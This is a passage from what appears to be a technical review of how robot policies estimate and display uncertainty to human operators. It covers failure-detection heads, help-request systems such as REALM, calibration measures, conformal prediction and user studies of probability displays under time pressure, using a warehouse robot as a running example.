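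| Disturbance | Workspace camera | Wrist camera | Instruction | Robot state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One typing error in the instruction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Workspace camera moved 4 cm and 6° | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lights at 40% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Target moved 10 cm | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
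| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Instruction for objects that aren't there | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Keller and colleagues point out that much of this separation is automatic, because a head that reads only the instruction can't react to a camera. The useful finding is that most heads do react to their own input. Separate readings can also catch faults that a combined one misses. When the reported gripper position was wrong by 3 cm, one of the whole-policy heads scored 0.50 and the two-version method only 0.62.

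In the last row, each input is familiar by itself and only the combination is wrong. Heads that read the inputs after the policy has mixed them detected this, with values up to 0.99. But mixing also makes a head respond to changes in other inputs, so it is less reliable for locating the problem.

For the warehouse robot, such heads would not separate the three faults usefully. Padded wrap should raise the camera readings and leave the instruction and robot state readings normal, which would direct the operator to the camera image. Glare on the tape would do the same, although it needs a different remedy. If the robot has parked 0.4 m too far along the aisle, every reading could stay low, because the carton in view, the instruction and the reported position are all ordinary.

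A high reading may also reflect a harmless change. The instruction head flagged a single typing error as reliably as a complete rewording. In a separate test, mild image noise raised the wrist camera's reading without reducing the success rate. Once the robot is moving, it is harder to tell which input is the source, because a strange instruction leads to strange movements, which then produce strange images. Keller and colleagues say that the heads do not establish which input caused a failure or what would fix it. They suggest that the readings could prompt someone to check a camera or rephrase an instruction, but no operator tried this in their study.

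These heads estimate uncertainty for a whole camera image or a whole instruction, not for a region of the image or a single word. Keller and colleagues list several methods from outside robotics that trace an uncertainty estimate back to individual input features, but they did not apply them to a robot policy.

OpenVLA's entropy can be read separately for each of the seven numbers it outputs, which describe movements of the gripper rather than of the arm's individual joints. A display could therefore show that uncertainty is low for height but high for closing the gripper. When Tang and colleagues tuned their weights to predict failure, the gripper got the maximum weight in all four sets of tasks, and vertical movement got it in two. This fits the common-sense view that robots fail when they grasp and lift. A designer can use the weights to choose which readings to watch, but an operator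 who learns that the grip is uncertain still doesn't know whether the cause is glare, wrap or a bad position.

### REALM: lights for the kind of help

An operator who can't tell why a policy is uncertain may still be able to give the right help. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) uses the pattern of the policy's uncertainty to choose what kind of help to ask for. If the sampled movements split into two clear paths, the operator can pick one with a button. If they vary mostly in one respect, such as the gripper's angle, the operator can correct that alone. If they scatter everywhere, the operator should take full control.

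The software samples 50 possible movements and estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of help. For a choice between two paths, it sorts the samples into two groups and measures the spread left within each. For a correction, it hands the direction of greatest spread to an imaginary operator and measures the rest. With $\bar h(m)$ for the average entropy that remains after help of kind $m$, the value of asking is

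$$V(m)=\lambda_m\,\frac{h_{\max}-\bar h(m)}{h_{\max}-h_{\min}}$$

The fraction is 1 when the help removes as much uncertainty as a person can, and 0 when it leaves as much uncertainty as possible. The factor $\lambda_m$ is smaller for help that takes more effort. The table uses factors from the user study and invented values for the fraction.

| Kind of help | $\lambda_m$ | Two clear paths: fraction | Value | No pattern: fraction | Value |
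|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Choice of two paths | 0.954 | 0.97 | **0.93** | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Correction in one direction | 0.885 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Full remote control | 0.862 | 1.00 | **0.86** | 1.00 | **0.86** |

When there are two clear paths, the robot asks the operator to choose one, and when there is no pattern, it asks the operator to take full control. Full control always gets a fraction of 1 because the method assumes that the operator knows what to do, which may not be true of someone who has just looked up from another task.

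Ten people with little or moderate experience with robots tried the system on a real arm. The arm had to pick up a key-shaped piece, fit it into a holder and drop it in the red or blue bin that matched its colour. The policy had no camera, so only the person could see where the piece lay, how the holder was turned and which colour was right. Lights near the gripper showed what help the robot requested: white for none, red for a choice, yellow for a correction and green for full control. In the comparison condition, the robot handed over full control whenever the variance of its sampled actions passed a threshold.

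All ten participants finished the task in both conditions. With REALM they needed significantly less time and input, and seven preferred it, but workload didn't differ significantly. Some of the reduction in input comes from the design, since a button press counts as less input than steering the arm. Hagenow and Shah also could not find a comparison threshold that reliably caught the choice of bins without handing over control needlessly elsewhere, which is a reason against using a single variance figure.

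The lights showed people what to do, and participants didn't have to work out what had gone wrong, because the robot always lacked one of three facts, all in plain view, and each participant had practised three times. A red light over the two bins makes sense to someone who knows that the arm can't detect colours. In the warehouse, a green light would be right for the padded wrap, but it would look the same if the arm were shaking for some other reason.

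Hagenow and Shah concede that a policy trained on several valid paths will also vary, so the robot may ask for help it doesn't need. They think this is a small burden when the request is a button press. They also mention the more serious error, in which the robot is wrong but confident. The light then stays white, as it would for a warehouse robot that moved without hesitation towards the neighbouring carton. In their study, the operator could not take over unless the robot asked.

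### Learned requests for help

A robot can also learn from experience when to ask for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 134 simulated episodes in which a robot explored tunnels and people sometimes gave it a new waypoint. The network learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after help. The robot mostly asked for help when its predicted progress alone was low, and more often if its predicted progress after help was high. These predictions are closer to a predicted chance of success than to the other kinds of policy uncertainty.

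Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three 10-minute sessions while checking pictures of objects it had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, the robot sent an alert when it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, the network controlled when the robot sent alerts.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
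|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The differences in area, alerts and workload are significant, but the differences in trust are not. People also rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful, so they don't seem to have noticed that the learned alerts were better timed.

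Participants said they based their decisions mainly on what they could see the robot doing. They stepped in when it stopped, slowed down or went back over ground it had covered. The alerts helped most when participants were focused on the pictures. This fits the driving studies, in which the heartbeat display seems to have worked by getting people to look up in time.

Nobody in this experiment saw an estimate of the policy's uncertainty, so it can't show whether seeing one would have changed these habits. It also can't show whether the alerts helped people understand the trouble, because the logs don't reliably distinguish types of failure. In addition, a robot stuck in a passage is easy to spot from its behaviour. An arm moving smoothly towards the wrong carton gives the operator no such cue, and an uncertainty reading would help only if it rose.

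## Checking that confidence figures are calibrated

Engineers can compare any of these estimates with the outcomes of past runs to check calibration and discrimination before operators see them. An estimate can be good on one property and still be useless because it is poor on the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

Let $C$ be the confidence attached to a run and $Y$ its outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate at every level:

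$$P(Y=1\mid C=c)=c\quad\text{for every } c$$

As with the policy alarms, AUROC measures discrimination, which depends only on the order of the values. For confidence, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Software sorts $N$ runs by confidence into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of runs that succeeded, and averages the gaps:

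$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose the warehouse robot attempts 100 picks. The confidence is 0.9 on 60 of them, and 42 of those succeed. It is 0.5 on the other 40, and 18 of those succeed. The success rates are 0.70 and 0.45, so

$$\text{ECE}=0.6\times|0.70-0.90|+0.4\times|0.45-0.50|=0.14$$

Most of the error comes from the picks marked 0.9, which an operator is least likely to check.

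The table compares these figures with two alternatives for the same 100 picks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

| Figures shown | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5, as above | 0.14 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 on every pick | 0 | 0.500 | 0.240 |
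| 0.70 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.225 |

Showing 0.60 every time gives perfect calibration because 60 of the 100 picks succeeded, but it gives the operator no information about any particular pick. Recalibrating by replacing 0.9 with 0.70 and 0.5 with 0.45 removes the calibration error on these picks, but the AUROC stays at 0.625 because the order hasn't changed. Recalibration that keeps the same order can't make the figures better at distinguishing failures from successes.

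### Four robot policies in simulation

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran this check on four policies: OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. The policies controlled simulated robot arms in LIBERO, a benchmark of household tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. Counting two compressed versions of OpenVLA, the study covered 22 combinations of policy and task set, with 500 trials each. Confidence was the average probability that the policy gave to the action tokens it selected, mostly measured before the robot moved. Training doesn't tie those probabilities to task success, so they might not match the success rate.

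| Policy and task set | Success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, "Object" tasks | 94% | 0.046 |
| OpenVLA, "Object" tasks | 88% | 0.060 |
| UniVLA, "Spatial" tasks | 97% | 0.162 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 53% | 0.381 |

These four rows include the best and worst of the 22 results. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on tasks they were good at, while UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. UniVLA's error of 0.162 on the "Spatial" tasks must be mostly underconfidence, because it failed in fewer than 3% of those trials, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.03 of the error.

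Calibration also changed during a run. In the six OpenVLA settings that Zollo and Zemel followed over time, it improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse again. They suggest this is because the probabilities describe only the next movement. Once the robot has knocked over a bottle, the task may be lost, but the policy can still give its next movement a high probability. An operator who takes over after a failure might therefore see a high confidence figure that is a poor guide to whether the task can still succeed.

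Averaging all the readings so far separated successful runs from failed ones better, but it usually made calibration worse. By the end of a run, even the group with the lowest averages still had high confidence, although almost all of its runs had failed. (Whole-run averages did badly in Tang and colleagues' tests, so the best way to combine readings probably depends on the task.)

### Rephrased instructions and separate corrections

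Zollo and Zemel tested two ways to reduce calibration error. The first, a prompt ensemble, uses a language model to rephrase the instruction 20 times, for example by changing "pick up" to "grasp". The software averages the policy's confidence across the versions, while the robot acts only on the original instruction. The ensemble reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on the "Spatial" tasks and from 0.151 to 0.116 on the "Goal" tasks. ECE changed little for the other three policies, and MolmoAct's rose very slightly.

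The Brier score barely changed, falling only from 0.150 to 0.145 even on OpenVLA's "Spatial" tasks, where the ECE fell most. The ensemble seems mainly to have brought the confidence figures closer to the overall success rate, which does little to help an operator identify a failing run.

The second method builds on Platt scaling, a standard form of recalibration. Engineers take some runs with known outcomes and fit a curve that converts each raw confidence $c$ into a corrected one:

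$$g(c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha c+\beta)}}$$

The number $\alpha$ stretches or compresses the scale, and $\beta$ shifts it up or down. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate curve for each of the seven numbers that describe a movement, then averaged the corrected values. This was likely to help because the calibration error differed between the seven by up to a factor of two. Separate curves consistently beat a single one, in some cases by almost 20%. Each fit used about 100 trials with known outcomes, which are easy to run in simulation but could mean dozens of dropped cartons in a warehouse.

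All these results come from simulated tasks much like the ones the policies were trained on. Zollo and Zemel warn against treating the results as evidence that the policies are safe to deploy.

### Low calibration error, little information

For flow-matching policies, which have no token probabilities to average, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) scores how unfamiliar each step is compared with successful demonstrations, then uses Platt scaling to convert the score into a probability of success. The paper tests this method on one such policy in simulation and compares it with a constant confidence figure.

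| Figure shown | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rate, the same on every run | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Simple classifier trained on labelled runs | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant has the lowest calibration error of the three, although it can't distinguish one run from another. VLAConf is clearly the most informative. Part of its advantage may come from telling hard tasks from easy ones, because each task set mixes ten tasks. Keller and colleagues found that much of the apparent success of other policy estimates came from separating tasks by difficulty.

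Huang and colleagues also tested Zollo and Zemel's prompt ensemble on a version of OpenVLA. During runs, its ECE was better than VLAConf's (0.028 against 0.119), but its Brier score was worse (0.165 against 0.107). The robot succeeded in 77.7% of those runs. Showing 77.7% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.173, so by that measure the ensemble was barely more informative than a constant.

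In another simulated test, researchers used VLAConf to choose which runs to hand briefly to an expert policy. Help in 10% of runs raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, while help in 9% of runs chosen at random raised it to 89.7%. However, the researchers chose the runs by looking back over complete recordings, which a live system can't do. The expert was also software, so the test doesn't show how well this would work with a person, who would first have to catch up on what the robot was doing.

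There is less evidence from real robots. Huang and colleagues ran three tasks on a physical arm, with 151 runs in total, and conclude that the confidence figure remains informative. The last column of the table below gives the Brier score for showing each task's own success rate as the confidence figure on every run.

| Task | Successes | Brier score, VLAConf | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|
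| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant does slightly better on every task. The comparison is a little unfair to VLAConf because nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, and about 50 runs per task is a small sample. But the published figures don't show that VLAConf's scores distinguished successful runs from failed ones on the real arm, and the paper reports no AUROC for it.

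### When conditions change

A model is calibrated only for a particular set of conditions. Suppose that 95% of the warehouse's cartons are bare cardboard and 5% have padded wrap. When the policy's confidence is 0.9, the robot succeeds with 92% of the bare cartons and 52% of the wrapped ones. Overall, the success rate is

$$0.95\times0.92+0.05\times0.52=0.90$$

which is perfect calibration. If a new supplier then sends enough wrapped cartons to make up half the stock, the success rate at 0.9 drops to 72%. The software still shows 0.9.

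In that example the robot had already handled some wrapped cartons, so its engineers could have measured the problem. If the training data had contained no wrapped cartons, there would be even less reason to trust the confidence figure. Training adjusts a network's scores to fit the examples it has, but doesn't ensure that the scores are sensible for other inputs. Zollo and Zemel cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that networks are especially likely to be miscalibrated when the task differs from the training data.

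Huang and colleagues tested VLAConf with changed lighting, camera positions, object layouts and other conditions, refitting the Platt curve for each changed benchmark using labelled runs from that benchmark. The average calibration error was only 0.02 to 0.04, but because of the refitting, this doesn't show that an old curve stays accurate under new conditions. Engineers could refit the curve a few weeks after the new supplier's first delivery, but an operator who takes over on the first day has only the old one.

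Even if conditions stay the same, calibrated figures can mislead operators who take over, because they mostly see the runs that went wrong. Suppose the detector's labels are correct in 90% of the cases marked 90%, and the pick fails 5% of the time when the label is correct and 60% when it is wrong. Out of 1,000 such picks, 45 fail with a correct label and 60 fail with a wrong one. An operator called to one of those 105 failures sees "carton 90%", but the label is correct in only 43% of them.

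In this case, the detector's 90% is well calibrated across all picks, but the operator needs a figure for failed ones. If engineers have records of which labels were right in past failures, they can recalibrate on those failures alone and display 43% after a failed pick.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of correcting a confidence figure, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. To set it up, engineers need $n$ past cases with known answers and an error rate $\varepsilon$ that they are willing to accept. For each case, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. They sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position

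$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

as the threshold $\hat q$. For a new input $x$, the set includes every answer whose probability is high enough:

$$S(x)=\{y:\,1-p(y\mid x)\le\hat q\}$$

With 80 past cases and $\varepsilon=0.15$, $k$ is 69. If the 69th score is 0.70, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. For the warehouse detector described earlier, the set for the plain carton would be "carton". For the carton with the plastic lid, at 56% carton and 39% tote, the set would be "carton or tote". For the carton with glare on its tape, it would be "carton or background", which is more helpful than an empty space on the screen. This method can't help with objects for which the detector has no candidate box.

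The method works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 80, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 81 positions. The chance that it lands at or below the 69th, called the coverage, is therefore at least 69/81, or just over 85%.

Coverage is an average over all cases. If one carton in five is wrapped, an 85% guarantee could mean 95% coverage for bare cartons and 45% for wrapped ones. Coverage also doesn't measure how useful the sets are, since a set that lists every possible answer always contains the right one.

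The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case could have appeared anywhere among the old ones without looking out of place. The first delivery of padded wrap or the first fog of the winter breaks this assumption. The sets may get longer in such conditions, which would be a useful warning, but this isn't guaranteed. If the model gives a high probability to a wrong answer, the set contains only that answer and looks no different from a correct one.

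### Choosing which kind of help to request

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses conformal prediction to choose among three responses. A robot arm generates ten possible plans, and a learned model predicts what each would do. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, and another picks the one that matches the instruction, or "none of the above". Conformal prediction turns this choice into a set of plausible options. If the set contains a single plan, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question, such as which of two bins they meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements by hand.

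An operator who receives one of these requests learns roughly what kind of problem the robot has, which a percentage doesn't show. People also intervened less often. When the task was to place a cup in one of two bins, they intervened in 6% of the steps on average, compared with 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered the request.

Yuan and colleagues set the threshold from 80 cases, aiming for 85% coverage, and report reaching that target in simulation and in two tasks on a real arm. But they drew the 40 test cases from the same distribution as the 80. The guarantee assumes this match, so the tests don't show whether coverage holds when conditions change. They do account for one kind of change by recalibrating whenever learning from human corrections has shifted the policy's behaviour. The guarantee also assumes that the descriptions of the predicted outcomes are accurate.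 With padded wrap, the prediction model could show a firm grip when the real one would slip, and the set would then contain one confident but wrong plan.

### Prediction sets for object detectors

Object detection is a harder case because a box needs the right position as well as the right label. Liu and Mohanty applied conformal prediction to two general-purpose vision models on street scenes in normal and bad weather. Coverage was dependable for segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel, but detection was more difficult.

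Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea (2024) built a driver display on the same method in *AR-CP*. On a dataset of road scenes with 11 types of road user, label sets with about 90% coverage contained six labels on average. Another way of scoring the labels gave sets averaging 1.2 labels with 97% coverage, so a long set may reflect the scoring method as much as the detector's uncertainty.

Operators can't read six labels at speed, so the display shows the narrowest category that includes them all. "Car or truck" becomes "four-wheeler", and "bicycle or car" becomes "vehicle". The broader category is right at least as often as the set of labels, so the coverage guarantee still holds. But the category can be too broad to be useful, as when a set includes both a pedestrian and a car and the narrowest category for both is "thing".

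Doula and colleagues tested this on 15 licensed drivers, who wore a virtual-reality headset and counted road users of one type, such as cyclists, in scenes with snow, heavy rain or darkness. They scored 10.3 on average with the broad category, 8.6 with a box that listed the full set, and 4.3 with no display. They also reported the least mental load with the broad category.

The result favours a simpler display, but the two displays also differed in format. The broad category appeared as a 3D model drawn over the object, while the full set of labels appeared as text beside a box. People may have done better with the 3D model simply because they had nothing to read. They also didn't have to take over or work out what had gone wrong. The full set might be better for diagnosis, since a word like "container" doesn't show which labels are in doubt.

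### What a low-confidence flag is worth for diagnosis

Even a well-calibrated detector may not help an operator decide whether detection caused a failure. Calibration describes how often the detector is right at each level of confidence. To diagnose a failure, the operator needs to know how much more often confidence is low in failures caused by detection errors than in other failures.

Suppose detection causes 40% of the warehouse robot's failures. The display shows a flag when the detector's confidence is low, and the flag appears in 70% of detection failures and 20% of the rest. Once the flag appears, the chance of a detection fault is

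$$\frac{0.40\times0.70}{0.40\times0.70+0.60\times0.20}=0.70$$

If the flag instead appears in 50% of the other failures, the chance is only 48%.

| Flag appears in other failures | Detection fault, if flag | Detection fault, if no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 20% |
| 50% | 48% | 29% |

In the second case, the operator started at 40% and has learned very little. The flag catches detection failures as well as before, but it also appears too often when something else is wrong.

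In practice, one fault is likely to set off several flags. A robot that has parked in the wrong place sees the shelf from an odd angle, which can lower the detector's confidence. Padded wrap may cause problems for the detector as well as the policy. In Keller and colleagues' tests, dimming the lights raised the readings for both cameras. When one fault sets off several flags, the operator can't tell from them which part of the machine is at fault, and adding more readings to the display won't change that.

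A flag that identifies the right cause in 70% of flagged failures is still useful, but it would mislead an operator in the other 30% if they treated it as certain. Before outlining the carton, the operator should spend a few seconds checking the robot's position against the map.

To estimate these percentages, engineers need past failures with known causes, so ordinary logs of successes and failures aren't enough. With 100 such failures, 40 of them due to detection, the 70% could easily be off by 14 percentage points and the 20% by 10. If the true figures were 56% and 30%, the flag would raise the chance of a detection fault only to 55%.

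### People who work with a wrong figure

Calibration would matter less if operators learned to discount a figure that is always too high. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond to miscalibrated figures in two online experiments, each with 126 participants. Participants guessed whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

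In the first experiment, participants received no feedback on whether they or the AI were right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. In the second experiment, participants were told about the miscalibration at the start and got feedback during ten practice photos. About three-quarters recognised it.

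| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Accuracy gain, no help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

When the AI's confidence figures were ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40% of the AI's benefit. They followed more wrong advice when it was overconfident and rejected more good advice when it was underconfident.

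Warning people about the overconfident AI made them too careful. They followed wrong advice less often but also rejected good advice more often, so they gained hardly anything overall. They also trusted the AI's answers less, though the answers were as accurate as before. Their choices suggest that they treated the whole system as less competent, when they could have just subtracted ten points from each figure.

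Guessing cities is very different from taking over a robot, and the participants had no deadline and nothing to lose. Li and colleagues note that people may act differently when the stakes are high. An operator who works with the same robot for months gets far more practice than ten photos provide, but may never find out whether a particular reading was right, and the robot's calibration error is unlikely to stay at ten points. The experiments are a fairly good reason to correct a figure before showing it rather than rely on a warning in the manual.

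### Which figures to show, coarsen or withhold

Engineers can make this decision separately for each figure. They need two sets of runs with known outcomes that they haven't used for recalibration. One set should come from normal work and the other from conditions in which takeovers happen, such as glare, new packaging and worn floor markings. For each set, they compare the displayed confidence with the success rate, compute the AUROC, and check whether the figure has a better Brier score than a constant value.

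| Result | What to display |
|---|---|
| Separates failures from successes and matches the success rate in both sets | The number |
| Separates failures in both sets, but the numbers are wrong in the takeover set | Two or three levels, such as "low" and "normal" |
| Separates failures only in normal work | Nothing at takeover |
| Doesn't separate failures in either set | Nothing |

Coarse levels are suitable only when the robot is right more often at higher confidence figures. Replacing an overconfident 94% with "normal" hides the false precision, but it would mislead an operator looking at the padded wrap just as much.

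Expected calibration error (ECE) is unreliable when measured on few runs. If 100 runs all have a true and displayed chance of success of 90%, and engineers sort them into ten bins of ten, the ECE will average about 0.07 through luck alone. With so few runs, a difference of 0.02 between two methods means little. It is better to use fewer bins and to examine each high-confidence failure, since those are the cases that would mislead an operator.

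A confidence figure that passes a calibration check may still not help identify the cause of a failure, so engineers should also count how often it is low for each known cause. If it is low about equally often for all of them, the display can use it as a general warning but shouldn't attach it to one component with a label such as "detection uncertain", because the data don't show that detection is the cause.

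When a confidence figure fails the check, the display can often show a plain fact instead, such as "last scan match 40 s ago" or "no carton found at this location". These facts need no calibration, and the operator can compare them with the camera picture. Engineers should repeat the check after every software update and every lasting change in the stock or the building, because either can undo the calibration.

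## How people read probabilities under time pressure

A well-calibrated probability can still mislead an operator who misunderstands what it refers to. People misread uncertainty displays even when they have plenty of time, and an operator taking over has only seconds to notice the mistake. In time-limited experiments, showing uncertainty has mostly made people more cautious without making them more accurate.

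### Mistaking uncertainty for something definite

Hurricane maps often show a "cone of uncertainty", a region meant to contain the storm's path 66% of the time. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020) found that people tend to see no risk just outside the edge, although about one storm in three should leave the cone. Operators can make the same mistake with the ellipse around a robot's position. They will probably notice its edge, too. An eye-tracking experiment by Rose, Rose and colleagues, *Effects of uncertainty visualization on attention, arousal, and judgment*, found that people spent longer on uncertainty information, and looked more at its bounds, when it was part of the image.

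Some people misread uncertainty as some other quantity. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) call this a "deterministic construal error" in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. For example, someone who sees that tomorrow's high will be between 18 and 24 degrees may take 18 for the overnight low.

Car displays can cause the same error. Hecht, Danner and colleagues (2020), in *Does a Confidence Level for Automated Driving Time Estimations Improve the Subjective...*, designed a symbol to show the confidence level of a car's estimate of how many minutes it could keep driving itself. They first showed four versions to five people without explaining them. Four people thought a vertical bar showed the time remaining, and most made the same mistake with a ring-shaped bar. People found a medium level hard to interpret in every version. The sample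 is tiny, but a designer who puts an unlabelled bar beside the word "carton" should expect some operators to read it as battery charge or progress.

### Why 70% is not yes

Software often converts a probability into a definite status before anyone sees it. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, surveyed 172 users of OneBusAway, an app that predicts bus arrivals. Many of the users' worst experiences involved a wrong status, such as "departed" for a bus that hadn't arrived yet. Kay and colleagues point out that reducing any noisy estimate to a category will cause such errors.

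An operator who sees 70% and treats it as yes makes the same reduction mentally. Whether that is reasonable depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the label is right, $c$ the time a check takes, and $W$ the time lost if the robot acts on a wrong label. If the check always catches the error, it is worth doing when

$$(1-p)\,W>c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p<1-\frac{c}{W}$$

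Suppose the warehouse operator needs four seconds to read the carton's label in the camera picture, and a wrong pick wastes two minutes. Checking the label is then worthwhile whenever confidence is below about 97%, so the operator should check at 62%, 70% and 95% alike.

Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc that gives designers a reason to be cautious about doing this sum in advance and displaying only the advice. People had to decide when to salt roads, given a forecast and a budget. Those who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who were told the best choice. Kay and colleagues think this is because even the best advice sometimes leads to precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and people stop following the advice after this happens a few times.

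### Alarms and base rates

People also misjudge alarms by forgetting how rare failures are. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 picks and 20 fail. An alarm about as accurate as the two-version policy alarm described earlier might sound in 13 of the 20 failures and in 196 of the 980 successful picks. Only 13 of those 209 alarms, or about 6%, would be correct, but an operator who has heard that the alarm catches 65% of failures could easily think that each alarm has a 65% chance of being correct.

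Probabilities are easier to reason about as counts than as percentages. Kay and colleagues cite work by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in which people without special training more often reasoned correctly when a problem used natural frequencies, such as 10 out of 100, instead of 10%. In a related study, counts helped more medical experts work out how likely a positive test was to be right. Neither result comes from people under time pressure, but a designer can work out the counts beforehand, so that an operator can read "About 1 alarm in 16 is a real failure" without doing any arithmetic.

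The word "confidence" can also mislead, because it doesn't specify what the confidence is in. Suppose a carton label has a 95% chance of being right, the robot's position has a 90% chance of being good enough, and the policy succeeds in 90% of picks when both are right. The chance that all goes well is then

$$0.95\times0.90\times0.90\approx0.77$$

An operator who sees only "confidence 95%" may read it as the chance that the pick will succeed. This is a plausible guess based on the wording, not an experimental finding, though three of the five people in Hecht and colleagues' preliminary test asked for text to explain the symbol. "Label right: 95%" would be harder to misread.

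### Choosing a landing site in 25 seconds

*Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* tested how a deadline affects such readings in a helicopter experiment. The 34 participants, who were not selected for any relevant background, imagined they were rescue pilots in the Swiss mountains. Each map marked six possible landing sites and used colour to show how steep the ground was. A site had to be flat enough, at least 100 m from cables and at least 200 m from ski lifts. If several sites qualified, participants were supposed to choose the one closest to the casualty.

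On half the maps, black dots covered areas where the slope might be more than 5° off, enough to put a site in a different steepness class. Half the participants had 25 seconds per map and saw a countdown, while the rest had no time limit.

About 89% of the answers were acceptable, and neither the dots nor the deadline made a significant difference. But the estimate of the dots' effect is imprecise. If people chose correctly 90% of the time without the dots, the data are compatible with anything from about 79% to 93% with them.

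The dots changed which acceptable site people chose. The odds of picking a flatter site further from the casualty were 3.9 times as high with the dots as without them. If half of the people had chosen the flatter site without the dots, about 80% would have chosen it with the dots. The deadline made no significant difference to this shift.

The researchers interpret the shift as loss aversion, a tendency to weigh possible losses more heavily than equal gains. It could also be sensible, because a site in the middle steepness class might be too steep if the map is wrong there, and the dots marked that risk. The shift also meant a longer trip to the casualty, and the experiment doesn't establish whether avoiding the risk justified the extra distance.

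The dots also slowed people by 2.2 seconds on average, almost entirely in the group without a deadline. The delay estimated from the statistical model was about 4.2 seconds for that group and 0.2 seconds for the group with the countdown. People in a hurry may have used the dots efficiently, or they may have spent less time thinking about them. They still made the same shift towards flatter sites, which favours the first explanation.

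The accuracy figure excludes the 28 of 272 maps (about 10%) on which the group with the deadline ran out of time. In a takeover, running out of time would be a failure, because the car would reach the obstacle before the driver had decided what to do. The time limit did not significantly increase reported distress, so the experiment tested the effect of a deadline more than the effect of stress.

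### Experienced operators and the worst case

Air-defence operators also became more cautious. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), 22 experienced air traffic operators had a few minutes to identify aircraft from unreliable sensor data and decide which needed attention first. Half saw the uncertainty displayed as line thickness, translucent circles around positions, and a track-quality number between 0 and 1.

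The operators who saw the uncertainty needed fewer attempts to settle on an aircraft's identity. They also called more aircraft hostile or suspect and gave them higher priorities. They took no longer, reported no extra workload, and were not significantly more accurate or confident. The researchers suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake.

Fear of blame could have a similar effect. Some of the bus users Kay and colleagues surveyed didn't want to see uncertainty, and five of them feared that seeing it would make them responsible for the decision. That concern is realistic for a remote operator whose every click is logged.

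More caution isn't always safer. The warehouse operator can check an extra label with little risk, but a driver who brakes hard for a doubtful object on a motorway may cause a collision behind, and an air-defence operator who wrongly calls an aircraft hostile could get it shot down.

### Formats that hold up in a hurry

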